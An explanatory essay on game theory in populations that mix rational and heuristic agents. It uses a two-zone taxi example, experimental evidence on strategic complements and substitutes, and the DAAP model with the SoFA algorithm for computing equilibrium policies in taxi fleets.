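# Rational and Boundedly Rational Agents in One Population: Equilibrium Policies, Heuristics and Welfare

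## Equilibrium policies, heuristics and ways of measuring welfare

In game theory, a mixed population is a group of agents who share one environment but choose in different ways. Some pick the action that is best for them given what everybody else does, while others follow a simpler rule, or heuristic, such as heading for the highest fare, copying the majority or choosing at random. The agents can be drivers, firms, families applying to schools or computer programs. Because each agent's payoff depends on what the others do, the two groups affect each other's payoffs. For example, a driver who follows habit changes the traffic that a calculating driver has to plan around, and the calculating driver's choice of route then changes the traffic for everyone.

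Most applications of game theory leave out heuristics and assume that every agent calculates and correctly expects what the others will do. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) surveys the evidence and concludes that people's first responses to an unfamiliar game often depart systematically from this standard, although experience with similar games tends to bring them closer to it.

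### Best responses and equilibrium

A *policy* is a complete rule for choosing actions, such as where to drive at eight in the morning and where at nine, including the probabilities if the agent randomises. A *best response* is a policy that maximises an agent's expected payoff given how the others behave. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing policy alone. Crawford and his co-authors split this into two assumptions, that agents best-respond to their beliefs and that those beliefs are correct, and a heuristic can violate either.

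Suppose 100 taxis must each choose between two zones of a city. Zone A has 60 customers who each pay 10, and zone B has 40 customers who each pay 8. If a zone has more taxis than customers, the taxis there share its revenue equally. So a taxi in A earns 10 if at most 60 taxis are there, and 600/n if there are n > 60.

If all the drivers are rational, they keep choosing A until crowding has eaten up its advantage, which happens when 600/n equals 8, at n = 75. The other 25 go to B, where each finds a customer. Everyone now earns 8. A driver who left A for B would still earn 8, and a driver who left B for A would get 600/76, or 7.89, so the split is an equilibrium. The fleet takes 800 in total, and 15 customers in B find no taxi. (Since taxis come in whole units, 74 and 26 is an equilibrium too. The difference is trivial and shrinks further in a larger fleet.)

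This is a small *congestion game*, in which each player chooses from a set of resources, such as roads, network links or taxi zones, and the payoff from a resource depends only on how many players use it. Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that every congestion game has at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The taxis' choices are also *strategic substitutes*, because the more drivers go to A, the less any one driver wants to go there. With *strategic complements*, an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it, as with a payment app that is more useful when more people have it.

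### Rational for each, worse for all

The best split of the fleet is 60 drivers in A and 40 in B. Every customer gets a ride, and drivers earn 600 + 320 = 920 in total. But this split is not an equilibrium, because a driver in B earns 8 and could earn 600/61, or about 9.84, by moving to A.

The customers in A already had taxis, so the newcomer brings in no new fares. The whole 9.84 comes out of the takings of the 60 drivers who were already there. A customer in B now goes without a taxi, so the fleet's revenue drops by 8. The driver gains 1.84 by moving, and the loss to the other drivers is an *externality*, an effect on others that the agent does not take into account. When fifteen drivers move for the same reason, the fleet's revenue falls from 920 to 800.

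The *price of anarchy* measures the damage as the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. Here it is 920/800 = 1.15, and a value of 1 would mean no loss. *Games with Rational and Herding Players* (Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) inverts the ratio when agents collect payoffs instead of paying costs, so the same fleet would score about 0.87 on that scale.

Several other measures of welfare are in use, and they can rank outcomes differently. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, define welfare as the sum of all players' payoffs, which ranks outcomes exactly as the *average payoff* does when the number of players is fixed. In the taxi example, the average is 8 in equilibrium and 9.2 at the best split. Ahmed, Varakantham and Cheng, in *Uncertain Congestion Games with Assorted Human Agent Populations*, a study of taxi fleets, also track the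 *minimum payoff*, the earnings of the worst-off taxi, and *starvation*, the shortage of taxis for waiting customers. Starvation falls from 15 customers to none when the fleet moves to the best split. The minimum payoff stays at 8, even though 60 drivers earn more at the best split and nobody earns less.

Averages for separate groups also need care. Suppose one company owns the 60 taxis in A at the best split and another owns the 40 in B, so the companies average 10 and 8. In equilibrium both would average 8, which would close the gap without making either company better off. A gap between rational and heuristic agents is therefore poor evidence that one group is harming the other. Detecting harm requires comparing what each group earns with what it would have earned in a different population.

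### Simpler rules

Two of the crudest heuristics ignore both payoffs and other agents. A *random* agent chooses each action with equal probability, and a *stubborn* agent always plays the same one. Shah and Marden, who call the random kind "confused", use both to represent a faulty component in an engineered system, such as a turbine in a wind farm.

A *greedy* agent optimises as though no other agents existed, which Ahmed and colleagues call local rationality. In the two-zone city, a greedy taxi driver always heads for A, since 10 is more than 8. A *majority-following* agent, like the herding players that Vyas and colleagues describe, takes whichever action is most common in the whole population, other herders included, regardless of its payoff. Free-riders differ because they copy others only when it benefits them.

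Models of limited reasoning lie between these rules and full calculation. In *level-k reasoning*, a level-0 agent ignores the others or acts at random, a level-1 agent best-responds to level-0 agents, a level-2 agent best-responds to level-1 agents, and so on. The usual example is a contest in which players pick numbers from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Random picks average 50, so a level-1 player picks 33 and a level-2 player picks 22. The picks reach the equilibrium of 0 only if this step is repeated endlessly. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, report that group averages in the laboratory typically fall between 20 and 35.

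Among the taxis, level-k reasoning gives odd results. Level-0 drivers spread evenly over the zones. A level-1 driver expects about 50 taxis in A and goes there for the full fare. A level-2 driver expects everybody in A, where a share would be worth 6, and goes to B. A level-3 driver expects everybody in B and goes to A. The choice flips with each level because each driver imagines that all the others sit exactly one rung below. Camerer and colleagues found the same cycling in a game about entering a market, and it is one of their reasons for preferring a *cognitive hierarchy*, in which a level-k agent expects a mixture of all the lower levels in their true proportions. The share of agents at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

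$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!},$$

where τ is the average number of reasoning steps. A τ of about 1.5 fits many of the games they examined. With that value, a level-2 driver expects two random drivers for every three level-1 drivers. That puts 80 taxis in A with a share of 7.50 each, so the driver picks B. A level-3 driver expects only about 55 taxis in A and goes there, as does every driver at a higher level, and the flipping stops.

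The Poisson form also implies that many players choose at random, about 22 per cent when τ is 1.5. This fits poorly with the level-k estimates that Crawford and colleagues survey, which usually put the share of level-0 players at or near zero and most people at levels 1 and 2. On that reading, level 0 mainly describes how level-1 players imagine others to behave. A simulation with a large random group may therefore be a fair model of broken machines, but it is doubtful as a model of the people in those experiments.

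*Quantal response* relaxes a different assumption. The agent chooses better actions more often, without always choosing the best. In the common logit version, the probability of action a is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda u(b)}},$$

where u(a) is the expected payoff of a, the sum runs over all available actions, and λ measures precision. At λ = 0 the choice is pure chance, and as λ goes to infinity it becomes an exact best response. If A pays 10 and B pays 8, an agent with λ = 1 picks A 88 per cent of the time, and one with λ = 3 does so 99.8 per cent of the time. Since λ multiplies payoffs, its size means little without their units: quote the fares in cents, and λ must shrink a hundredfold to describe the same driver. Nor does everyone orient the scale the same way. Evans and Ganesh (2024), in *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with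 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use λ for the strength of a constraint on reasoning, so that 0 stands for full rationality.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built an equilibrium from this rule, in which everyone responds quantally and correctly allows for the noise in others' choices. If all 100 taxi drivers had λ = 1, about 68 would choose A in equilibrium. A taxi in A would then earn about 0.77 more than one in B, and that difference would lead 68 per cent of such drivers to choose A. At a 75–25 split, payoffs in the two zones would be equal, so half of these drivers would choose each zone and the split would not last. As λ rises, the equilibrium number in A approaches 75.

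Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008) point out in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* that players in a quantal response equilibrium have accurate beliefs but make errors in their choices, whereas players in a cognitive hierarchy best respond to beliefs that can be wrong. Ahmed and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their boundedly rational drivers have a limited level of reasoning and a finite λ, and look only a limited number of periods ahead.

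### Two meanings of "perfectly rational"

The phrase "perfectly rational" covers two kinds of agent who behave alike only when everybody is rational. *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta, 2000) gives them separate names in a laboratory study of 18 two-player games. The *Equilibrium* type plays its Nash equilibrium strategy whoever its opponents are. The *Sophisticated* type best-responds to how often the actual subjects chose each action. Few subjects resembled either type, and level 1 and level 2 together described between 65 and 90 per cent of subjects.

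Evans and Ganesh use rock-paper-scissors to illustrate the difference between an equilibrium policy and a best response. The equilibrium policy plays each move a third of the time. Against an opponent who always plays scissors, it wins as often as it loses, while the best response is to play rock every time. The taxi case shows the same difference less starkly. A driver who knows that 90 other taxis are in A tonight would expect 600/91, or 6.59, from joining them, so she goes to B for 8. A driver who plays the equilibrium of an imagined all-rational fleet still goes to A three-quarters of the time.

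For five sets of experiments, Camerer and colleagues compared what a hypothetical player would have earned by best-responding to the subjects' actual choices with what the player would have earned by best-responding to the equilibrium forecast. In four of the sets, best-responding to the forecast captured between 3 and 39 per cent of the available gain. In the fifth, made up of games whose equilibrium requires randomising, subjects earned 328 points on average. A player who knew the actual frequencies of their choices would have earned 708, while one who trusted the equilibrium would have earned 17 points less than the average subject.

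In the market entry game, the closest of the five to the taxi problem, the forecast added 2 points out of a possible 58. This is probably because entering and staying out yield about the same payoff in equilibrium, so a belief in equilibrium gives almost no guidance on which to choose. However, all these figures are for a single well-informed player. When many players respond to the real frequencies, they change them, and the gains shrink.

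A rational agent in a mixed population has to best-respond to both the other rational agents and the heuristic ones. An *equilibrium policy* in such a population is one from which no rational agent can gain by deviating alone, given how everyone else behaves. This definition does not require the heuristic agents to best-respond.

Ahmed and colleagues call a taxi driver perfectly rational in this sense, as Vyas and colleagues do a rational player among herders. *Playing the Wrong Game* (2014) instead models imperfection in road traffic as a bias in the costs drivers act on, so a driver may read the traffic correctly and still take the wrong road. A rational driver in that setting acts on the true costs.

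*Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (2024) uses "fully rational" even more loosely, for simulated firms that explicitly optimise a reward rather than follow fixed rules. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), these firms learn by trial and error from their own profits in a market that also contains the rule-followers. This pushes them towards a best response to the actual mix of firms, but they are called "fully rational" whether or not they reach it.

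### What a convergence guarantee promises

Nothing so far explains how 100 drivers would come to split 75–25. In a congestion game part of the answer is a *potential function*, a single function of everyone's actions that changes by exactly the deviator's own gain whenever one agent switches. For the taxis, with n of them in A, it is

$$\Phi(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} u_A(k) + \sum_{k=1}^{100-n} u_B(k),$$

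where u_A(k) and u_B(k) are the earnings per taxi when k taxis are in that zone. If one driver moves from B to A, the first sum gains the term for the driver's new earnings and the second loses the term for the old ones. Every selfish improvement therefore raises Φ, and since there are only finitely many ways to arrange the taxis, drivers who switch one at a time must eventually stop at an equilibrium. Φ is not the fleet's revenue. Between the 60–40 split and the 75–25 split it rises from 920 to about 933, while revenue falls from 920 to 800.

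The argument fails if the drivers all switch at once. Suppose everyone goes to A on Monday and earns 6. If each driver best-responds to the previous day's choices, everyone goes to B on Tuesday and earns 3.20, returns to A on Wednesday, and keeps alternating. *Fictitious play* damps these swings by having each agent best-respond to the others' average past behaviour. From the same start, the drivers choose A, B, A and A on the first four days, so the average number in A over those days is exactly 75. After that, the average keeps fluctuating, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

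However, no one earned 8 on any of those four days. Average behaviour approaches equilibrium, but daily behaviour swings from one zone to the other. These swings do no harm if a planner simulates the days on a computer and gives drivers only the resulting policy, which is to go to A with probability three-quarters. But drivers who learned this way on real streets would experience every swing.

So the value of a convergence guarantee depends on what converges, in which games, and who has to run the algorithm. Convergence may be slow, and players may reach an equilibrium with a total of 800 instead of 920. Some algorithms are designed to reach the best total. Shah and Marden examine one that, in a broad class of games, leads players to spend nearly all their time at the welfare-maximising actions in the long run, as their rate of experimentation shrinks towards zero. The theorem requires every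 player to follow that algorithm, which by definition doesn't happen in a mixed population.

Ahmed and colleagues prove that if their planning algorithm stops changing its policies, no perfectly rational driver has a reason to deviate. Their proof that it does stop covers only the case where the remaining drivers are greedy. They have no such proof for the more elaborate behavioural rules, though the algorithm settled within two hours on every problem they tried.

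## When rational agents offset the others and when they amplify them

Heuristic drivers in the two-zone city put taxis where rational drivers would not, and the rational drivers move in response. Sometimes this response produces *full offset*, meaning that total behaviour is the same as if everyone were rational. In other kinds of game, rational agents move in the same direction as the heuristic ones, and a few heuristic agents can then change total behaviour substantially.

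### Random and greedy drivers

In the all-rational fleet, 75 taxis go to zone A and 25 to zone B. If 40 of the drivers are replaced with random ones, and we assume for simplicity that these divide evenly (in practice they would be off by a few taxis), each zone gets 20 random drivers. The 60 rational drivers still prefer A until it holds 75 taxis, so 55 of them go there and 5 go to B. The split is again 75–25, and an observer could not tell from the traffic that 40 drivers had chosen at random.

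Random drivers choose B more often than drivers do in equilibrium, and rational drivers offset this by leaving B. They can do so only until half the fleet is random. At that point, the random drivers alone put 25 taxis in B and every rational driver is in A, so each additional random driver changes the number of taxis in B.

Greedy drivers all head for A, and rational drivers compensate by going to B. This works until the greedy drivers alone fill A's 75 places.

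| Heuristic drivers | Taxis in A and B | Fleet total | A rational driver earns | A heuristic driver earns, on average | Minimum payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 and 25 | 800 | 8 | – | 8 |
| 50% random | 75 and 25 | 800 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 80% random | 60 and 40 | 920 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 90% random | 55 and 45 | 870 | 10 | 8.56 | 7.11 |
| 100% random | 50 and 50 | 820 | – | 8.20 | 6.40 |
| 75% greedy | 75 and 25 | 800 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
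| 90% greedy | 90 and 10 | 680 | 8 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 100% greedy | 100 and 0 | 600 | – | 6 | 6 |

A fleet in which four out of five drivers toss a coin therefore earns 15 per cent more than a fully rational fleet, which is the highest total possible. In equilibrium, A has 15 taxis too many. Random drivers reduce this excess, while greedy drivers add to it. The share of random drivers also matters, because if the last 20 rational drivers start tossing coins, too few taxis go to A. Ten customers there then find no taxi, while 50 taxis in B compete for 40 customers.

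The thresholds follow from a simple count. If a share h of the drivers are heuristic and each goes to A with probability q, rational drivers can restore the 75–25 split as long as hq is at most 0.75 and h(1 − q) is at most 0.25. The largest share they can fully offset is

$$h^* = \min\left(\frac{0.75}{q},\ \frac{0.25}{1-q}\right).$$

This gives 1/2 for random drivers and 3/4 for greedy ones. For stubborn drivers who always go to B it gives only 1/4. Drivers who happen to pick A three times in four could make up the whole fleet without changing its average split. (Majority-following drivers have no fixed q, since what they copy depends partly on the rational drivers, and their threshold needs its own derivation.)

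A heuristic can have a low threshold without being harmful. Stubborn B drivers are the hardest of these to offset, yet each one beyond the 25th adds 8 to the fleet's revenue, up to a total of 920 when there are 40 of them. Offsetting restores the equilibrium, which here brings in less revenue.

### The slope of the best response

The taxis' choices are strategic substitutes, but a small model covers strategic complements as well. Let each agent choose a number, such as a price, and let a rational agent's best choice be

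$$a = (1-b)\,\theta + b\,\bar a,$$

where θ is what underlying conditions call for, ā is the average choice in the whole population, and b, which must be below 1, is the weight on that average. The choices are complements if b is above 0 and substitutes if it is below 0. If everybody is rational, they all choose θ whatever b is, so b makes no difference to the outcome until somebody in the population fails to respond.

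Suppose θ moves from 0 to 1, a share h of naive agents stay at 0, and the rational agents know this. The average is then (1 − h) times the rational choice. Putting that into the best response gives

$$a_R = \frac{1-b}{1-b(1-h)}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{(1-h)(1-b)}{1-b(1-h)}.$$

In a population that is half naive, rational agents with b = 0 ignore the others and move to 1, so the average is 0.5. With b = 0.8, they move only to 0.33, because going further would leave them too far from the others, and the average is 0.17. With b = −0.8, they overshoot to 1.29 to make up for the naive agents, who don't move, and the average is 0.64.

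If each group affected the average only in proportion to its size, the average would be 1 − h. The formula gives a lower value when b is positive and a higher one when b is negative. When one agent in ten is naive, the population completes 94 per cent of the adjustment at b = −0.8 but only 64 per cent at b = 0.8. At b = 0.9, that naive tenth prevents more than half of the adjustment.

Haltiwanger and Waldman (1985), in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality*, found that sophisticated agents, who forecast correctly, have a disproportionate effect where there is congestion, while naive agents, who don't, have a disproportionate effect where people gain from acting alike. Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*, applied the second result to macroeconomics, where one firm's decision to expand can make expansion more attractive to others.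 This logic doesn't require the non-responding agents to be foolish. Haltiwanger and Waldman (1991), in *Responders versus Non-responders*, recast it as a general framework for populations in which only some agents respond, with near-rational behaviour as one of several applications.

Rational agents can have a disproportionate effect without fully offsetting the others. In the half-naive population with b = −0.8, the average is 36 per cent short of where it should be, and in this model the shortfall disappears only as b goes to minus infinity. The taxi drivers achieve full offset because their best response is, in effect, infinitely steep. At the 75–25 split a driver loses nothing by switching zones, and a few more or fewer taxis in A make one zone clearly better. In the smooth model, by contrast, a rational agent has to move away from θ to compensate for others, and it gains less from each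 further step.

The static model also leaves out what happens after the first response. Bomfim (2000), in *Heterogeneous Forecasts and Aggregate Dynamics*, put the two kinds of agent into a standard model of the business cycle and added complementarity, meaning that each producer's output rises with the output of the whole economy. Every agent plans consumption, work and investment optimally, but some use a rule of thumb to forecast the others' output, assuming that last period's deviation from normal will fade at a constant rate. The sophisticated agents know the full model, including that rule. When complementarity is strong enough, even a minority of rule-of-thumb forecasters makes booms and slumps last longer than either their share of the population or the persistence of the underlying shocks would suggest. The strength of complementarity in real economies is much less certain. Bomfim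 cites estimates from two earlier studies that range from 0.1 to 0.49, and other estimates are higher. He found hardly any evidence on the share of rule-of-thumb forecasters, so he tried a wide range of values.

### Price-setting experiments

Fehr and Tyran (2007), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, tested the effect of the slope in the laboratory. Students played firms in fixed groups of four for 30 periods. In each period they chose a whole-number price from 1 to 30 and predicted the average price of the other three. Their payoff depended on their own price, that average and a "money supply", which the experimenters cut from 42 to 21 after period 15. The cut halved the average equilibrium price from 25 to 12.5 and left real equilibrium payoffs unchanged. Everyone was told about the cut and had ten minutes to study new payoff tables and choose a price, so a group of fully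 rational players would have moved to the new equilibrium prices at once.

Ten groups played a version with strategic complements and nine played one with substitutes. Away from the equilibrium, the best price rose one for one with the others' average price in the complements version and fell one for one in the substitutes version. Fehr and Tyran kept nearly everything else after the cut the same in both versions, including the equilibrium, its payoffs and the loss from a given mistake. They also made the equilibrium the most profitable outcome for the group. In pilot sessions without this feature, students had tried to keep prices high together, which would have been hard to distinguish from slow adjustment.

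| After the cut in the money supply | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average price in the first period, relative to equilibrium | 6.6 above | 1.2 below |
| Average expectation in the first period, relative to equilibrium | 8.0 above | 0.9 above |
| Players choosing exactly the equilibrium price, first period | 23% | 67% |
| The same, third period | 28% | 92% |
| Periods in which prices differed significantly from equilibrium | 8 | 0 |

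The gap came from differences in the players' expectations, not from careless choices. In both versions, more than 80 per cent of the prices after the cut were exact best responses to the player's stated expectations. In the complements version, half of the players whose equilibrium price was now 11 chose 21, the best response for someone who expected the others to keep charging their old prices.

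Fehr and Tyran attribute the slow price adjustment to two habits. *Money illusion* means treating an amount of money as though it were purchasing power. The payoff tables encouraged this because they showed each real payoff multiplied by the others' average price, which made outcomes with high prices look more lucrative than they were. *Anchoring* means starting from a familiar number, here the old price, and adjusting too little.

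They then ran simulations with rational players and *adaptive* players, who expect the others' average to be the same as in the last period. The smooth model explains the pattern. If a share h of agents best-respond to last period's average, the distance between the current average and θ is multiplied each period by

$$\frac{hb}{1-b(1-h)}.$$

When all agents are adaptive, this factor equals b, so the distance shrinks equally fast for b = 0.8 and b = −0.8, although with substitutes the average alternates between the two sides of θ. If half the agents are rational, the factors become 0.67 and −0.29. After three periods, 30 per cent of the distance remains with complements and about 2 per cent with substitutes. In Fehr and Tyran's simulations, a group of four adaptive players took until period 27 to adjust fully in either version. Making one of the four rational moved full adjustment forward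 to period 18 with substitutes, but only to period 26 with complements.

### Does the game change the number of naive agents?

No single mix of players fits both versions of the experiment, although the students came from the same university and faced the same equilibrium. The substitutes groups behaved much like simulated groups with one adaptive player out of four. The complements groups looked as though all four players were adaptive, once the simulation starts from their actual first-period prices. Fehr and Tyran also fitted the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong to the first period after the cut. The estimated share of level-0 players was 61 per cent with complements and 8 per cent with substitutes, or an average of roughly 0.5 and 2.5 steps of reasoning, respectively.

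Their explanation is that naive expectations are easier to notice, and cost more, when actions are substitutes. Suppose that all four players expect the old prices to continue. With complements, they choose prices slightly below the old ones, and each player's expectation is wrong by about 2 units. With substitutes, they cut their prices to 1 or 3 because they expect competitors' prices to stay high, and each is wrong by 22 to 24 units. A player who works through the consequences of her own expectation can see that something is wrong with it before she chooses. If this is right, h in the formula depends on b, and treating the share of heuristic agents in a population as fixed will understate the difference between the two kinds of game.

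The players' expectations complicate this reading. In the first period after the cut, complements players expected an average of about 20.5, and the actual average was about 19.1, so their expectations were sticky but not far wrong. A fully rational player who knew that many others would cling to old prices should have expected high prices too, and would have been hard to distinguish from them. The 23 per cent who immediately chose the equilibrium price had misjudged the others. Exactly correct expectations were about twice as common with substitutes, but they are easier to form when most of the others have already settled on the equilibrium. The experiment clearly shows that the slope matters, but it is less clear how much of the delay came from naive players and how much from rational players following them.

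An earlier experiment separates the two more clearly. In *Does Money Illusion Matter?*, Fehr and Tyran (2000) used a complements game in which the average equilibrium price fell from 18 to 6, and varied both the opponents and the payoff tables. Some students played against three computers programmed to give best responses. These students knew how the computers would react to every price, so they did not have to guess what their opponents would do. Others played against three people. In each case the tables showed either real or nominal payoffs.

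With computer opponents and real payoff tables, every student moved to the new equilibrium immediately. With nominal tables, 80 per cent still adjusted fully, and the average price was only 2.0 above equilibrium. Against human opponents, the average was 3.1 too high with real tables and 7.1 too high with nominal ones. One period later, average prices under the two types of table differed by 0.4 against computers and 5.2 against people. In the human groups with nominal tables, prices stayed significantly above equilibrium for twelve periods. These groups lost 26 per cent of their potential earnings over the first ten periods, compared with just under 14 per cent for those with real tables.

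So a mistake that few people made on their own became a large one in a group. Students with real-payoff tables had no trouble finding the best price when they knew how their opponents would behave, but only 35 per cent chose the equilibrium price in the first period when they played against other people. Under complementarity, rational agents may depart from the equilibrium price merely because they suspect that some of the others are naive.

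Later debate has been more about the psychology than the amplification. Petersen and Winn (2014), in *Does Money Illusion Matter?*, ran a new experiment based on this design and found no evidence that people preferred high nominal payoffs to high real ones. Participants did use nominal payoffs as a shortcut for choosing among prices with equal real payoffs. Petersen and Winn attributed most of the delay in price adjustment to the difficulty of the task, and its length mainly to the shape of the best responses. In a reply with the same title, Fehr and Tyran (2014) called this a misleading interpretation of both sets of data. They pointed out that prices adjusted much more slowly after a cut in the money supply than after an increase, as expected if people are reluctant to give up high nominal payoffs. The dispute matters little for a theory of mixed populations, because in both accounts some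 people adjust too little and the game gives others reason to follow them.

The more important limitation is the extreme design of the laboratory games. The best responses had steep slopes of 1 or −1, the groups had only four members, and Fehr and Tyran acknowledge that the payoffs in their comparison of complements and substitutes do not come from any usual market structure. The effect should have the same direction in real markets, but its size may differ.

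### Motives as well as mistakes

The same reasoning applies to agents who are fully rational but have different preferences. Camerer and Fehr connect the two subjects in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* (2006). They argue that a selfish minority can produce an uncooperative outcome if it gives a majority who care about others a reason to act selfishly too. Cooperation can likewise result when a minority who care about others make it worthwhile for selfish people to cooperate. Many people, for instance, contribute to a common project only as long as others do. For them contributions are complements, so a few free-riders can cause cooperation to collapse. But if selfish people expect these contributors to withdraw their help from anyone who cheats, they may contribute as well.

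Heuristics are harder to measure because an agent who passes up money may be doing so on purpose. In *Piercing the “Payoff Function” Veil*, Fenig, Gallipoli and Halevy (2025) tracked how participants in an interactive experiment arrived at their choices. Most came close to maximising their monetary rewards given what they believed about the others. A second group could identify the money-maximising actions but systematically chose something else. Unlike theirs, Fehr and Tyran's experiment had removed the main reason for such behaviour by making the equilibrium the best outcome for the group. In the taxi game, where drivers would all do at least as well at the 60–40 split, a driver who stays in B may be public-spirited rather than confused, but the other drivers' best response to her is the same either way.

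### When offsetting fails

Even when actions are substitutes, rational agents can offset the others only if there are enough of them. With 90 greedy drivers, 30 customers at B still have no taxi even if the ten remaining drivers all go there. How many rational agents are enough depends on the heuristic and on how steep the best response is. Fehr and Tyran write in a review that a minority of rational agents "may suffice" under strategic substitutability, and 25 rational drivers are enough to offset 75 greedy ones. But in the smooth model with b = −0.8, a population that is one-quarter rational completes only 38 per cent of the adjustment.

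To offset the others, rational agents also need room to overshoot. In the half-naive population with b = −0.8, they compensate by choosing 1.29. If no agent can go above 1, because a factory is at capacity or a price has a ceiling, they choose 1 and the average is 0.5, the same as if they had ignored the naive agents. The taxi thresholds have a similar cause. A driver can be in only one zone, so once every rational driver has left B, they cannot reduce the number of taxis there any further.

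Finally, rational agents can offset the others only if they know how the others behave. Suppose half the fleet chooses at random and the other 50 drivers, believing that everyone is rational, choose zone A with probability three-quarters. Zone A then has 62.5 taxis on average and the fleet takes about 900, whereas well-informed drivers would have brought the total back to 800. If the heuristic half is greedy instead, zone A has 87.5 taxis and the fleet takes about 700. The drivers' false belief removes the offset in both cases, which helps the fleet in the first and hurts it in the second.

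When actions are complements, rational agents don't amplify the naive agents' inertia if they are unaware of it. They believe that everyone is responding to the change, so they go all the way to 1, and a half-naive population reaches an average of 0.5 instead of 0.17. This may not last, since Fehr and Tyran report that the expectations of their players with complements became very sticky after the first period, once those who had jumped to the new equilibrium had seen what the others were charging.

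A rational taxi driver only has to predict how many taxis will be in each zone, without knowing which of the other drivers are greedy or random, or why. If the mix of drivers is stable, she can predict most of this from past traffic. The prediction is hardest just after conditions change, when past behaviour is a poor guide and the heuristic agents are furthest from where they should be.

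## Computing an equilibrium policy among agents who follow heuristics

A rational driver who tries to predict the number of taxis in each zone faces a circular problem, because the numbers depend partly on other rational drivers making the same prediction. Ahmed and colleagues built a model and an algorithm to address this problem in a fleet where some drivers follow heuristics. The algorithm can handle a whole city's taxis, but the proof that it converges contains an error, and only part of the result holds once the error is corrected.

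### The DAAP model

The two-zone game ends after one choice, but in a real shift a driver makes a series of choices, and her passengers determine many of her moves. If a passenger wants to go to the airport, she starts her next search there. The Distributed decision model for Assorted Agent Populations (DAAP) is roughly a congestion game with these involuntary movements added. It extends DDAP, an earlier model with identical agents, from Varakantham, Cheng and colleagues' *Decision Support for Agent Populations in Uncertain and Congested Environments*.

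In DAAP, a taxi's state is the zone it is in, and its action is the zone where the driver would like to go next. The model also specifies how many taxis start in each zone and how many customers want to travel between each pair of zones in each period. Suppose zone s has C customers, of whom f(s,s′) want to go to s′, and d taxis. If there are at least as many customers as taxis, every taxi gets a passenger, and the passengers' wishes alone decide where it goes. If there are more taxis than customers, a driver who intends to go to zone a ends up in s′ with probability

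$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{f(s,s')}{d} + \left(1 - \frac{C}{d}\right)\mathbf{1}[a = s'],$$

where the last factor is 1 if s′ is the intended zone and 0 otherwise. Take a station with 60 customers, 40 bound for the airport and 20 for the harbour. If 100 taxis are waiting, each has a 40 per cent chance of a trip to the airport, a 20 per cent chance of a trip to the harbour and a 40 per cent chance of leaving empty for wherever the driver likes. With only 50 taxis, two-thirds go to the airport and one-third to the harbour, whatever the drivers intended.

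The other taxis affect both what a driver earns now, as in any congestion game, and where she will be next.

Agents belong to different types if they differ in their payoffs, movements or notion of rationality. Drivers range from perfectly rational to greedy, or *locally rational*, which the model counts as level 0. Ahmed and colleagues describe the cases in between with three numbers: the precision λ, the level of reasoning L and the number of periods T that the driver looks ahead. A driver with (λ, L, T) = (1, 0, 1), for example, chooses noisily, ignores everybody else and considers only the next fare.

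### SoFA step by step

The algorithm, SoFA (Soft-max based Flow update for Assorted Populations), is a form of fictitious play. It starts with some policy for each type, then cycles through the types repeatedly, carrying out four steps for each.

1. Compute the distribution. From the starting positions and everyone's current policies, the movement rule gives the expected number of taxis in every zone in every period.
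2. Compute the type's response. Once these numbers are fixed, so are the earnings and the chance of finding a passenger in each zone, and one driver's problem becomes a *Markov decision process*, a planning problem for a single agent facing known probabilities. A computer can solve it by working backwards from the last period. For locally rational drivers, the other taxis count as zero.
3. Average the response with past ones. If x is the average so far after k rounds and x̃ is the new response, the new average is (kx + x̃)/(k + 1).
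4. Turn the average into a policy, and stop if the policy has not changed.

The x in step 3 is a flow, which measures how often drivers of this type are in a zone at a given time and choose a given action. Averaging flows gives more weight to a response in the places where it sends many taxis. If one round's response sends hardly anybody to the airport at noon, its instructions for drivers there at that time should have little weight in the average.

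Without averaging, every driver responds only to the latest distribution, which in the two-zone city sent the whole fleet back and forth between A and B. Liu, Zhang and Yao (2026), in *Markov Population Potential Game*, saw the same failure in a much larger artificial game with 200 states, 200 actions and 100 periods. With pure best responses, the policy changed about as much in late rounds as in early ones. Averaging converged, but slowly. In a smaller version with 50 periods, it took 47 rounds to reach a given tolerance, while an algorithm that climbs a potential function took 2.

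### Planning against a distribution

In an unrestricted game with 8,000 taxis and 79 zones, roughly the size of the Singapore problem, a best response might depend on exactly which taxi is in which zone. There are 79 to the power of 8,000 such arrangements, a number with more than 15,000 digits. In DAAP, a driver cares only about how many taxis are in each zone, so she needs 79 × 48 = 3,792 numbers for a day of 48 half-hour periods. Drivers of the same type can also share one randomised policy, so each round requires only one planning problem per type, and adding taxis does not make the computation harder.

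The theory of *mean-field games* uses the same idea, assuming infinitely many agents who each respond to the distribution of the others and are too small to shift it alone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the usual computation as a loop of "solve, roll out, repeat" and notes that, among the models it covers, only the mean-field ones require an amount of computation that does not depend on population size. Ahmed and colleagues distance their work from an earlier mean-field method because it assumed that the distribution stays constant over time, which is unrealistic for taxis at rush hour. Finite-horizon mean-field games let the distribution change from period to period, and SoFA is close to the fictitious play that later authors studied for these games.

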